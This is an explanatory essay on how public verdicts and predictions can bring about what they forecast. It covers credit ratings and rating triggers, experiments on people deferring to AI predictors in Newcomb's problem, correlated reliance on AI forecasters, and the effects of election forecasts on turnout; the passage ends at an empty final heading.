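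People sometimes have to act on a verdict even if they disagree with it. A fund's rules may require it to sell a bond whose credit rating falls below a certain grade, and a loan contract may raise the borrower's interest rate after a downgrade. Such rating triggers need a public verdict, or at least one that both sides can check, because a lender can't easily enforce a clause that depends on a third party's private opinion.

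A public verdict can be influential even if it tells people nothing new. Suppose every investor already knows that a firm is in trouble. A downgrade adds no information, but it forces some funds to sell because their rules require a minimum rating, and other investors may sell first because they expect this. A contract could refer to an AI system's forecast in the same way, and the forecast would then move money even if nobody found it persuasive.

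### Authority over one's own choices

People may also change their behaviour because they believe someone has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies were based on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

A participant sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if a predictor earlier guessed that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if the predictor guessed they would take both. The participant doesn't know the guess, and nothing they do now can change what is in the boxes.

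One argument for taking both boxes is that Box A adds a dollar whatever is in Box B. But if the predictor is usually right, people who take only Box B usually find $3 there, while people who take both usually find Box B empty and leave with $1. Philosophers call the first way of thinking causal, because it is based only on what the choice can bring about, and the second evidential, because it is based on what the choice indicates the predictor has already done.

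In the first study, Naito and Shirado told 100 participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, and 100 others that a random picker wheel had decided what went into Box B. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, giving up a guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% in the wheel group. In the second study, with 601 participants, 42% to 45% took only Box B with an AI system and 15% did with a random device. Letting participants chat with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. No AI system made real predictions in any of the studies, so the effect came entirely from what participants believed.

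The reasoning of participants who took only Box B is less clear. With these payoffs, even someone who treats their own choice as evidence about the prediction should take Box B alone only if they think the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the second study's AI groups put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which would make Box B alone worth an expected $1.86 and both boxes $2.14. Those who took only Box B rated the AI about as accurate as those who took both did. Naito and Shirado infer that the two sets of participants differed in whether they connected their own choice with the prediction.

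Some participants' explanations suggest a different motive. One tried to outwit the AI by taking only Box B, expecting it to have predicted the careful choice of both boxes. But Box B would have been empty if the AI had predicted that, so this participant had either misunderstood the rules or forgotten them. Some of the measured effect may therefore reflect confusion or defiance, although everyone had passed a comprehension check.

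The third study asked 303 people about three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether they would keep interviewing elsewhere. The participant must decide whether to turn down another company's interview. Across the three situations, people made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 11% of cases without a predictor, 27% with an AI predictor and 37% with a human expert. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that human experts also have this kind of authority, and may have more of it than AI.

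In the fourth study, 201 participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For about half of them the AI always predicted "only Box B", and for the rest it always predicted "both". The share of correct predictions nevertheless rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The rise came mainly from participants for whom the AI always predicted "both". Box B was always empty for them, so taking it alone earned nothing. More of them took both boxes as the rounds went on, which they could have learned from the payoffs without regarding the AI as an authority. Even so, 31% still took only Box B in the last round, twice the share under a random device in the second study. The result also shows that a predictor's record can improve when its method has not, so an observer who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the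 AI was learning to predict its subjects.

In all four studies, people had to choose before they could see the prediction, and each prediction was about one person. The experiments therefore test whether people defer to a predictor's authority, but do not show what happens when an AI system broadcasts a forecast to a crowd. Someone who reads "most people will sell" learns what others may do, and no participant in these studies received that kind of information. Whether people accept an AI system's predictions about themselves is also a separate question from how far they believe its checks of other people's claims.

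### When many people consult one model

A crowd's average judgment is often good because individual errors cancel out. If 10,000 people each estimate a quantity with an independent error of about 10 points, their average will typically be off by about 0.1 points. If they all copy the same AI model's answer, their average will be off by as much as the model is, however many people copy it.

People who ask an AI assistant in private may not think about who else has asked it. In Morris and Shin's model, if the answer is as precise as a person's own information and r is 0.5, someone who thinks nobody else has received the answer gives it a weight of one half. Once everyone knows that everyone has received the same answer, the weight rises to two thirds. A popular assistant's private replies could therefore gain influence just because people realise how popular it is.

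Some evidence suggests that forecasting bots rely on the same few AI models. Metaculus surveyed the people who built bots for its spring 2026 tournament. The ten respondents with the best results had all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Teams of bots also stopped improving at about ten members and got worse as they grew larger. Wilson reports that in the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the top ten were almost level with them. Shared errors would help explain why extra bots add so little, but the larger teams also contained weaker bots, and these results can't separate the two causes. They also don't show whether people who read the forecasts then act alike.

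Public use of AI forecasters is growing. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of human experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). As Alexander notes, commissioning a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Now anyone can ask an AI forecaster a question immediately. Cheaper forecasts could lead to more varied opinions, but only if people consult systems that make different mistakes.

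In *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025) offer a conceptual model in which widely available AI forecasts shape what people expect of monetary policy and so become self-fulfilling. They also discuss eight strategies that central banks might adopt in response. Because the model is conceptual, it can show how this effect might arise but not how strong it would be.

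Suppose many investors ask the same model whether the central bank will cut interest rates, and its answer is that a cut is likely. They buy bonds, and long-term interest rates fall. The central bank may then cut its rate to avoid shocking investors who now expect it to, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling. Or it might decide that the fall in long-term rates has already made borrowing cheap enough and leave its own rate alone, in which case the forecast would have prevented the cut.

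Either way, the bank would find it harder to learn about the economy from the market. Morris and colleagues warned that the more successfully a central bank shapes the market's beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection" there. An AI forecaster that learns from market prices has the same problem. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its rationale for the April 2026 decision, the system relied heavily on the market. If investors traded on such a forecast, their trades would change the prices the system used for its next one.

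## Credit ratings and the borrowers they rate

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, usually given as a letter grade. Like a lender's risk score, a rating can help cause the outcome it predicts, because a downgrade raises a firm's borrowing costs and so its risk of default. The lower grade then looks accurate, although the higher one might have too if the agency had kept it.

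### How a downgrade raises costs

A downgrade can harm a borrower most directly through rating triggers, which are contract clauses that take effect when the borrower's rating falls. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011 working paper; journal article 2013) reports that 87.5% of firms surveyed by the rating agency Moody's in 2002 said they had triggers in their financial contracts. Some triggers raise the interest on a loan, while others force the firm to repay it early. A firm that relies on short-term loans faces a similar risk even without triggers, because it must regularly take out new loans and lenders can charge more after a downgrade.

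Rules tied to credit ratings make a downgrade more costly for a firm. Many funds and regulators accept only "investment-grade" bonds, meaning those rated above a certain level. Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* that a downgrade can stop pension funds from buying a firm's bonds and require banks and insurers to hold more capital against them. It can also make long-term contracts harder for the firm to win. Investors who face no such rules may sell as well.

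The agencies have struggled with this circularity. In December 2001, days after the energy company Enron collapsed, Standard & Poor's (S&P) explained that it usually left rating triggers, of which Enron had several, out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." Manso replies that leaving them out makes ratings inaccurate, because two firms that are identical except that one has a trigger will get the same rating but default at different times. S&P corrected its report in 2004, accepting that ratings could reflect triggers, but said that questions about circularity remained.

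### Two accurate ratings for one firm

Suppose a firm's earnings next year are equally likely to be anything from $20 million to $60 million, and it will default if they don't cover its interest. A rating agency gives a high grade to firms with less than a 20% chance of default and a low grade to the rest. The firm pays $25 million in interest if it has the high grade and $45 million if it has the low one. With the high grade, it has a 12.5% chance of earning less than $25 million and defaulting. With the low grade, it has a 62.5% chance of earning less than $45 million and defaulting, so either grade would be accurate.

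Manso's model is a richer version of this. The firm's cash flow varies randomly, and its owners keep what is left after interest. They may cover losses for a while in the hope that cash flow will recover, but they default if it falls low enough. The agency aims only for accuracy. It sets the cash flow required for each grade so that the grade matches a fixed range of default probabilities.

The two choices reinforce each other. If the agency demands more cash flow for each grade, the firm pays more interest in bad times, so its owners choose to default sooner. Default then becomes more likely at any given cash flow, so the agency must demand even more to stay accurate. In equilibrium, the owners' choice is the best response to the agency's standards, and those standards are accurate given that choice.

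Manso uses a theorem by Alfred Tarski to prove that an equilibrium always exists. The theorem requires each side's response to move in the same direction as the other side's choice, but unlike the 1954 proofs, it doesn't require the responses to be continuous. There is always a most lenient equilibrium, which Manso calls "soft", and a toughest one, though they may be the same. Manso finds the soft equilibrium by starting with the most generous standards possible, working out when the owners would default, setting standards that are accurate for that decision, and repeating until nothing changes. Starting with the harshest standards leads to the tough equilibrium.

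In Manso's base case, the firm's cash flow averages 1 in the long run and tends to recover after a dip. After-tax interest is 0.75 with the high rating and 1.3 with the low one, and bankruptcy destroys 20% of the firm's value. The present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10% of the firm's asset value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one.

This gap is large because the low grade carries a severe penalty, raising interest by 73%, to more than the firm earns in a normal year. Triggers don't always produce two accurate ratings. When Manso assumes that shocks to cash flow are permanent, so that the firm has no normal level to return to, there is only one equilibrium. The same is true if the interest on the debt is fixed, because the rating then has no effect on the firm.

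### Sudden downgrades

Suppose the firm in the first example will instead earn between $16 million and $56 million. Even with the high grade, its chance of default would be 22.5%, so that grade is no longer accurate. The agency has to give it the low grade, which raises its interest to $45 million and its chance of default to 72.5%. A $4 million fall in expected earnings has raised the chance of default by 60 percentage points, and the agency's rating was accurate both before and after.

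With a longer scale of grades, such a firm could fall several notches at once, which S&P called the "credit-cliff dynamic". Manso shows that the fall can also happen in stages. The agency toughens its standards slightly, the owners decide to give up slightly sooner, the agency has to toughen its standards again, and so on until they reach the tough equilibrium. In this model, a rating can suddenly fall several notches even if the agency has made no mistake, though people often take such a fall as proof that the agency ignored earlier signs of trouble.

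After Enron, Moody's announced that it would test whether firms could survive if their rating triggers went off. The firm in the original example would do badly on this test, since it would probably default if it had to pay $45 million. Manso argues that this isn't enough reason to downgrade it. The high rating is also accurate, and a downgrade would actually set off the trigger, which was only hypothetical in the test.

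### Rival agencies and issuers' fees

When two agencies disagree about a firm, its loan contract has to specify which rating counts. Manso cites a check of 50 contracts, of which 22 used the higher rating, 20 the lower and 8 an average. This choice can decide which equilibrium survives. Suppose one agency gives the firm in the original example a high grade and the other a low one. If the contract uses the lower grade, the firm pays $45 million and has a 62.5% chance of default, so the tough agency is right. An agency that wants to be more accurate than its rival therefore can't be lenient. If the contract uses the higher grade, the lenient agency is right instead.

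If the contract uses an average, competition leads to the tough equilibrium whenever one tough agency is enough to make the firm default immediately. These results assume that the agencies respond only to the firm's current cash flow. Manso notes that patient agencies could keep to a lenient standard if they also considered each other's past behaviour.

Manso's model also assumes that agencies compete to be accurate, but in practice they also compete for customers. *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation* (Chen, Lookman and colleagues, 2014) cites research showing that the quality of ratings from S&P and Moody's gradually declined after a third agency, Fitch, entered the market. The model can't explain this decline, because every rating in it is accurate in equilibrium.

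Manso's most disputed suggestion is that the rated firm should pay the agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives. The agency would still care most about accuracy, but between two equally accurate ratings it would prefer the one that kept its customer in business. Most agencies already charge the firms they rate, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) cites a substantial body of research showing that this arrangement distorted many ratings. *Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023) notes that major agencies paid more than $1 billion to settle allegations that they had inflated the ratings of mortgage-related securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

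Manso accepts that fees can bias ratings and requires them to be small compared with what an agency would lose by damaging its reputation. That condition is hard to meet when a few large customers provide much of an agency's income, as they did in the mortgage market. The argument supports a fee that influences which of several equally accurate ratings an agency chooses, but not one large enough to buy an inaccurate rating. Manso also concedes that the tough equilibrium could sometimes be better if owners can change how the firm invests, which the model doesn't allow.

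### Ratings as a focal point

Ratings can also matter without any trigger, by helping investors agree on what to expect. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot and Milbourn, 2002) models a firm that borrows money and then chooses a project that its lenders can't observe. Suppose it borrows 100. A safe project returns 180 for certain, and a risky one returns 220 half the time and nothing otherwise. Lenders who expect the safe project ask for 100 back (ignoring ordinary interest). Those who expect the risky one ask for 200, because they will be repaid only half the time.

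If all the lenders expect the firm to choose the safe project, it keeps 80 by doing so, compared with an average of 60 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe project as they expected. If they all expect the risky project, the safe one wouldn't cover the debt, while the risky one leaves the firm 10 on average, so it chooses the risky one, again as they expected.

The agency in this model knows no more than the investors do. It obtains the firm's promise to choose the safe project and announces a "safe" rating. Some funds are allowed to buy only bonds with that rating, and they accept the rating as true. If these funds supply more than 60% of the loan, the firm owes less than 140 and does better with the safe project, whatever the other lenders expect. The other lenders can work this out, so they also ask for only 100. The rating is then a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because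 they expect others to do so.

Boot and Milbourn argue that agencies enforce such promises by putting a firm "on watch" before deciding whether to downgrade it. Moody's, for example, downgraded the telecoms companies KPN and France Telecom in 2000 and gave them 12 to 18 months to reduce their debts to fit their new ratings. A downgrade after a period on watch does carry information, because it suggests that the firm broke its promise. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) developed this account in an article with the same title. Boot and Milbourn acknowledge a weakness in the 2002 paper. A rating would be most useful when investors disagree strongly, but this may also stop them from coordinating around it.

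Bayona and colleagues tested how ratings coordinate investors in a laboratory game with 230 students. In each of 15 rounds, five players decided whether to invest 100 units each in a firm run by a computer. The firm started with anything from a debt of 400 to a surplus of 200, and each player received a rough private estimate of this figure. A firm 150 in debt, for example, needed at least two investors to avoid default. Half the students also saw a public rating, which was A if the firm's debt was no more than 31 and B if it was larger.

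Firms rated B attracted an average of 0.40 investors out of five, compared with 0.83 for similar firms whose rating the players couldn't see, and were more likely to default. Firms rated A attracted 4.33 investors, compared with 4.03 without a visible rating, and more of them could afford the safer of two projects. The overall default rate didn't change significantly.

The ratings strongly affected how many other players each student expected to invest, and this expectation predicted students' decisions better than their beliefs about the firm's finances did. This supports the focal-point account, and the extra defaults among B-rated firms are direct evidence of a self-fulfilling rating. But the experimenters had told players that the agency estimated a B-rated firm's chance of repaying investors at 0%, a much blunter message than a real downgrade.

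### Effects on bond prices

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a downgrade hurt a firm or the firm was already in trouble. Many rules also refer to modern ratings, so investors may react to a downgrade without learning anything from it. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this second problem by studying the first ratings of corporate bonds, which John Moody published in April 1909. Moody graded nearly 1,300 railroad bonds from Aaa to E. No regulation or contract referred to the grades, and a few publicly available measures explain more than 80% of the variation in grades between railroads.

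The researchers grouped railroads whose bonds had similar yields. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at its current price, so it rises when the price falls. A grade from Moody counted as a negative surprise if it was lower than was typical for the railroad's group. The researchers compared bonds that received a negative surprise with bonds that had the same grade but no such surprise. After Moody published, yields on the first set rose 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than yields on the second, or about 3% to 5% of the average yield. Before that, the two sets had shown no difference in trend.

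Prices moved even though investors could have calculated most of these grades themselves. Bernstein and colleagues think that simple letters helped less expert investors understand complicated accounts. They support this with their finding that ratings narrowed the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, which tends to be wide when dealers fear that some customers know more than they do. But investors may also have used the grades to predict how other investors would value a bond. By November 1909, a popular magazine was printing tables that compared the yields of bonds with the same grade, so anyone holding a bond with an unusually low yield for its grade could expect others to think it overpriced. The price data can't rule out this second explanation.

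In April 1982 Moody's split its grades into finer ones, so that an A-rated firm became A1, A2 or A3. It did this for all bonds at once, without warning, and the split didn't reflect any change in the firms' risk. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that when a firm's new grade was worse than expected, its debt lost value and its shares gained. Better grades had the opposite effect, and the total value of the firm didn't change in either case.

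Shareholders can gain from a bad grade because they keep the profits if a risky firm does well, while lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. The grades seem to have changed investors' beliefs about risk, and so shifted value between the two groups. If a worse grade had also made a costly bankruptcy much more likely, the firm's total value should have fallen. The study therefore contains no sign of the losses in Manso's tough equilibrium, although splitting existing grades may have been too mild a change to cause them. Boot and Milbourn interpret the result as firms switching between safe and risky strategies, but in their model the safe project is worth more on average, so a switch should also have changed the firm's total value.

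A third episode changed bonds' labels but not their ratings. In January 2005 the investment bank Lehman Brothers announced that its widely used bond index would define investment grade by the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings, instead of the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings. The change moved 57 bonds into the investment-grade category. It gave no new information about the firms and didn't affect the bonds' status under any regulation.

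Chen and colleagues found that by the time of the announcement, these bonds' yields had fallen by 21 basis points more than expected, about half the usual yield gap between the grades just above and below the investment-grade line. Insurance companies and investment-grade funds bought the bonds. Yields also fell on bonds too small to join the index, so buying by index funds can't explain the whole effect. In this case the label itself moved prices, because many investors based their buying on it.

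Regulators' use of credit ratings can also affect how much firms pay to borrow. Manso cites a study of the Canadian agency Dominion Bond Rating Service, whose ratings US regulators began to recognise in 2003. Bond yields then fell for firms that Dominion had rated more highly than other agencies had.

### Effects on investment and default

Unless a trigger goes off, a firm whose bond falls in price pays more interest only when it next borrows. A rise of 26 basis points would then add $260,000 a year to the cost of borrowing $100 million. That is far below the 73% increase in Manso's base case, so the price studies show that ratings influence investors but not that they cause firms to default.

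Almeida and colleagues found evidence of a larger effect on what firms do. Agencies rarely rate a company above its home government, so when they downgrade a government, they also tend to downgrade companies rated at or above the government's level, even if nothing has changed at those companies. Somewhat weaker companies, rated just below that level, usually keep their ratings.

The study compared 73 companies at or above this ceiling with similar ones below it. In the year of the government's downgrade, investment at the first group fell by 8.9 percentage points, from 26.6% to 17.7% of their capital, compared with a fall of 2.6 points at the others. Yields also rose more for companies at the ceiling. Most of the downgrades happened during financial crises, when firms had few other ways to raise money, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary times.

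This is good evidence that ratings can change what companies do, but the study does not cover default. Lower investment could raise or lower the risk of default, since it saves cash now but may reduce later earnings. Default is also rare, so a study of only 73 companies would have had little chance of detecting a change in it.

An agency's record of predicting defaults can't show whether its ratings help cause them. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1958 study that found that early ratings predicted later defaults well, but ratings that helped cause defaults would also have a good record. Comparing firms that have triggers with firms that don't is also misleading. According to research that Manso cites, agencies are reluctant to downgrade firms with triggers, so those they do downgrade may already be in worse trouble. Evidence that real ratings cause defaults is therefore much weaker than evidence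 that they move prices.

### Ratings and recommendations from AI

Direct evidence on AI-issued credit ratings is even scarcer, partly because the established agencies don't claim to issue any. The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026) reports that the agencies have publicly focused their AI tools on research and analysis rather than on producing ratings.

The closest older evidence concerns "robo-analysts", research firms that produce share recommendations largely by automation. Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2020) studied seven such firms in *Man versus Machine*. Their sample contained more than 76,000 recommendations from 2003 to 2018, according to the Irish Times' *Who needs human analysts when you've got robo-analysts?* Share prices reacted only weakly to these firms' recommendations, even though their "buy" recommendations performed better than those of human analysts. Coleman and colleagues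 suggest this was because robo-analysts were less prominent and some investors distrust algorithms. The sample ends before ChatGPT's release, however, and investors may now be more willing to follow a machine.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) provides newer evidence that AI advice affects markets. The study compares each of 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. During outages, small investors made 6.3% fewer trades, their opinions about each share appeared to diverge more, and short-term price volatility was 9% lower. He concludes that ChatGPT leads small investors to trade alike and overreact together. This fits the concern that people who consult the same model will share its errors, although some estimates behind the overreaction finding are only weakly significant.

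The outages also can't show how prices respond to a particular AI verdict, because He could not see investors' questions or ChatGPT's answers. Those answers were private, unlike a published rating, which investors know others have seen. Another study of ChatGPT outages was more favourable. *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, reports its preliminary finding that ChatGPT's benefits for the efficiency of share prices may outweigh its risks.

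Other recent work evaluates the quality of AI recommendations rather than the effects of acting on them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested four AI systems and found recurring mistakes, including financial misconceptions and reliance on outdated data. Such a mistake in a widely read AI rating could cost a firm with a rating trigger money, but only if its lenders had agreed to count that rating toward the trigger.

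## Election polls and forecasts and the vote

An election forecast can change the result only by changing what people decide to do, unlike a credit downgrade, which can raise a borrower's costs by contract even if nobody believes it. Some voters may stay home, and others may vote for a different candidate. Turnout is easier to study than vote choice, because many election offices record who voted but ballots are secret.

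### Staying home or changing sides

Many theories of turnout start from a rule that the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out in 1968. A person votes if

P × B + D > C.

P is a person's estimate of the chance that their vote will decide the election. B is how much they would gain if their side won, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty, and C is the burden of voting, such as an hour in a queue. A forecast of an easy win lowers P, so people whose sense of duty doesn't already outweigh the burden should be more likely to stay home. In a large electorate, though, the true value of P is close to zero whatever the polls show, so a forecast will matter little to people unless they overestimate P or care a great deal about how the result affects millions of others.

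Polls can also affect whom people vote for, by drawing them to the expected winner (the bandwagon effect) or to the expected loser (the underdog effect). Someone whose favourite is polling at 10% may vote strategically, choosing one of the two leaders to keep the other out. Voters have no reason to do this in a two-candidate race, so a shift towards the leader there must have another cause.

A bandwagon effect can occur without anyone changing sides, because the leader's share also rises if the other candidate's supporters are discouraged and stay home. Suppose a candidate would win 52,000 votes to 48,000 if nobody published a forecast. If a forecast makes the leader's supporters complacent and keeps 5% of them home, along with 2% of the other side, the leader's share falls to 51.2%. If it keeps 5% of each side home, the share stays at 52%, so a forecast can lower turnout a good deal and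 still be right about the result.

### Voting after the result is known

The clearest evidence of an effect on turnout comes from French presidential elections. Before 2005, all of France voted on a Sunday. At 8 p.m. Paris time, television channels announced estimates from exit polls and early counts, which were usually within 0.3 percentage points of each candidate's final result. Polling stations were still open in the French territories in the Americas, and in French Polynesia it was 9 a.m. Since 2005, these western territories have voted on the Saturday before, when nobody yet knows the mainland result.

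Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared France's western territories with its eastern ones, which had always voted before the mainland result came out. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, average turnout rose from 55% to 64% in the east and from 46% to 65% in the west. Before rounding, the rise in the west was about 11 points larger. They conclude that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about that much, although their estimates range from 6 to 18 points depending on the statistical model. They found no significant change in parliamentary elections, where each territory chooses its own representatives and the mainland result doesn't settle the local contest. This makes it less likely that some other local change raised turnout in the west.

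Voters in the western territories had an unusually good reason to stay home. They made up only about 1.5% of the French electorate, so their votes could almost never overturn the mainland result. An ordinary poll leaves voters much less certain of the outcome.

The evidence on whom they voted for is weaker. When the leading candidate's margin on the mainland was one point larger, their margin in the western territories was on average about 1.2 points larger before the reform and about four points smaller after it. Morton and colleagues interpret the change as a bandwagon effect that ended when voters no longer knew who was winning. But their data include only two presidential elections after the reform, in 2007 and 2012, and a lack of information can't explain why the territories would turn so sharply against the mainland's favourite. The pattern may partly reflect which candidates were popular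 there in those years. The data also can't show whether people had changed sides or the loser's supporters had stayed home.

A study of California's 2008 presidential primary, which Morton and colleagues cite, compared small precincts that required everyone to vote by post with precincts that let people wait until election day. Candidates who had already withdrawn did better in the postal precincts, while Barack Obama, the front-runner, did worse. These results are consistent with late news leading people to abandon hopeless candidates and support the leader. However, people who waited heard other campaign news as well as polls, so polls may not explain the whole difference.

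Mainland voters can also learn the likely result early, because Belgian and Swiss media publish French exit polls while voting continues. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* examines that year's presidential runoff, when these media released their figures with unusual confidence. Turnout fell by around 3 to 4 points after the release, and at first the fall was larger near the Belgian border. That suggests the leak had some effect, but turnout had followed similar trends in earlier elections without the same kind of release. The study found no clear benefit to either candidate, though it couldn't rule out a small underdog effect that cut the winner's margin by about one point.

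### The Danish referendum of 2009

An exit poll can also appear to raise turnout. On 7 June 2009, Danes voted on whether the monarch's first-born child should inherit the throne regardless of sex. The change needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of eligible voters. Polls had left no doubt about the majority, so the outcome depended on turnout. That afternoon, the channel TV2 published an exit poll predicting that only 37.9% of eligible voters would support the change. Turnout then picked up, and 45.1% of eligible voters supported it. A newspaper credited the exit poll with saving equal rights in the royal family.

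*Exit Polls and Voter Turnout* (Andersen and Jensen, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show why this conclusion is unreliable. If people know that an exit poll is coming, some who might otherwise have voted earlier will wait to see whether their vote is needed. Others may vote early, hoping that a promising exit poll will encourage people on their side.

The simplest version of the model has two voters who both want a proposal to pass, and one vote is enough. Its passing is worth 1 to each voter. Each voter's cost of voting is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 1.5 (negative for people who enjoy voting), and neither knows the other's cost. Without an exit poll, each votes if their cost is below 0.5, because there is a 50% chance that the other will stay home. The proposal passes 75% of the time.

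Now suppose an exit poll will reveal whether anyone has voted by the afternoon. Anyone with a positive cost waits, since the other person may make the trip unnecessary. Only people who enjoy voting, a quarter of the total, vote early. The exit poll shows no votes 56% of the time. When that happens, each person votes if their cost is below 0.6, and at least one does in 64% of these cases.

The exit poll raises the proposal's chance of passing only from 75% to about 80%. In 36% of such referendums, the proposal looks set to fail in the afternoon but passes by evening. About 87% of these proposals would have passed without an exit poll, because at least one of the late voters would have turned out anyway, although a newspaper would credit the exit poll every time.

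An exit poll could have a different effect with more voters or a different threshold, so the model can't show whether TV2's poll saved the Danish proposal. A Gallup poll a week earlier had found that 40.2% of people planned to vote for the change, so the race was already close, and many of those who voted that evening may have intended to vote all along.

Andersen and Jensen also describe two theoretical papers on polls published before election day. In both, supporters of the more popular side rely on each other to vote, while supporters of the less popular side make more effort. Polls then raise total turnout but reduce the majority's chance of winning, which would be an underdog effect even though nobody changes sides.

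### Win probabilities and vote shares

Forecasters can describe the same race in ways that sound very different. Suppose polls put a candidate at 52%, with a standard error of two points. A newspaper might call the race a statistical tie, because the margin of error is plus or minus four points. But if polling errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning. Websites such as FiveThirtyEight made such win probabilities familiar to American voters.

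In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 people a forecast for an imaginary Senate race, randomly assigning them to see the candidate's expected vote share, the probability of winning, or both. Under the study's assumptions, a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw "55%" expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw "87%" expected 64.6%, a landslide.

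Win probabilities therefore made the race look less close than it was, but vote shares led people to underestimate the candidate's chance of winning. People who had seen the 55% share put that chance at 59.6% on average, far below 87%. Even those who had seen the 87% figure answered only 69.9%. Some people also confused the two measures. Among those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave almost the same number when asked for the expected vote share.

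To see whether this affected behaviour, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 other people play a voting game for money. In each of five rounds, a player belonged to one of two teams, saw a forecast and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. The difference between winning and losing was therefore $4, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if their vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the round.

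Players voted less often as the win probability moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points from even. In further tests, the number of players in a round had no detectable effect on voting, although a single vote is less likely to decide the result in a larger group. Players seem to have judged roughly whether the contest was close rather than calculating their chance of deciding it.

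Vote shares had no detectable effect, but this doesn't establish that people ignore them. The shares were never more than 10 points from 50%, so the study could measure their effect only roughly. The estimated effect per point was 0.13 percentage points, not far from the 0.17 for win probabilities.

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016. Forecasters gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one point each. But the game showed no sign that being ahead discouraged players from voting more than being behind did. If forecasts discourage both sides equally, they don't help either, so the argument depends on Clinton's supporters having seen more of the forecasts or taken them more seriously. The sites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and more than 30% of Democrats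 in a large national survey expected a comfortable win for one candidate. This makes the explanation possible, but a game with $1 votes can't show how many real voters stayed home because of forecasts.

Forecasts can also influence an election through people other than voters. Shortly before the election, James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress that he was reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails. He later said he had been certain she would win. If a less confident forecast would have made him more cautious, the forecasts changed the campaign through his decision.

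### Experiments in real elections

For *One in a Million* (2017), Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues ran experiments during real campaigns and checked official records to see who voted. In 2010 they enrolled over 16,000 registered voters in 13 American states that were electing governors. About a third received no survey, and others didn't respond, so the main comparison covers 6,705 people. The researchers chose two genuine polls in each state and showed each person one of them at random. The average lead was 2.3 points in the closer polls and 16.3 points in the others.

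Before seeing a poll, the typical person in the experiment thought there was a 10% chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the election. That had happened only once in 835 contested elections for governor since 1950. Seeing the closer poll raised this estimate by 2.5 points on average. Yet 71.9% of people who saw the closer poll voted, compared with 72.1% of those who saw the other one. With groups of this size, the margin of error for the difference is about two points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not one as large as seven points.

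In 2014 the researchers sent similar information by postcard to about 80,000 households. They again found no significant effect, and this time they could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 points from the closer poll. Westwood and colleagues object that nobody can check whether people read postcards, and cite a telephone experiment in which news of a closer race raised turnout among people who answered. Another telephone experiment, in a Massachusetts district whose previous election had ended in a tie, found no overall effect. The postcards alone would be weak evidence, but in 2010 people clearly took in the poll and their turnout still didn't change.

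Yang, Cai and colleagues, in *Swaying the Public?*, instead measured what people said they intended to do. They built a website with forecasts for the 2022 elections for governor and enrolled 1,327 people, of whom 1,020 saw a forecast. They randomly assigned each of these 1,020 people one of four displays, such as a chart of dots or an animation of falling balls.

The study found slightly stronger intentions to take part in politics, but this is not good evidence that forecasts raise turnout. Everyone who continued in the study saw a forecast, and nobody reported their intentions before seeing one. The rise was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in how likely people said they were to contribute to future campaigns. It appeared after the election, which could itself have caused it.

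The comparison between displays is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to them. When a Republican was the predicted winner, people who saw the forecast as two shaded bars rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher than those who saw a single dot chart. The display can therefore affect people's stated intention to vote, even if the forecast is the same.

Participants' comments before the election also suggest why an average effect might be small. In 29% of responses, people wrote that they would vote regardless or decide on other grounds. Some thought that seeing their candidate ahead would discourage voting (9%), but others thought it would encourage it (7%). Some also thought that seeing their candidate behind would discourage voting (6%), while others thought it would encourage it (9%).

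### Why the findings differ

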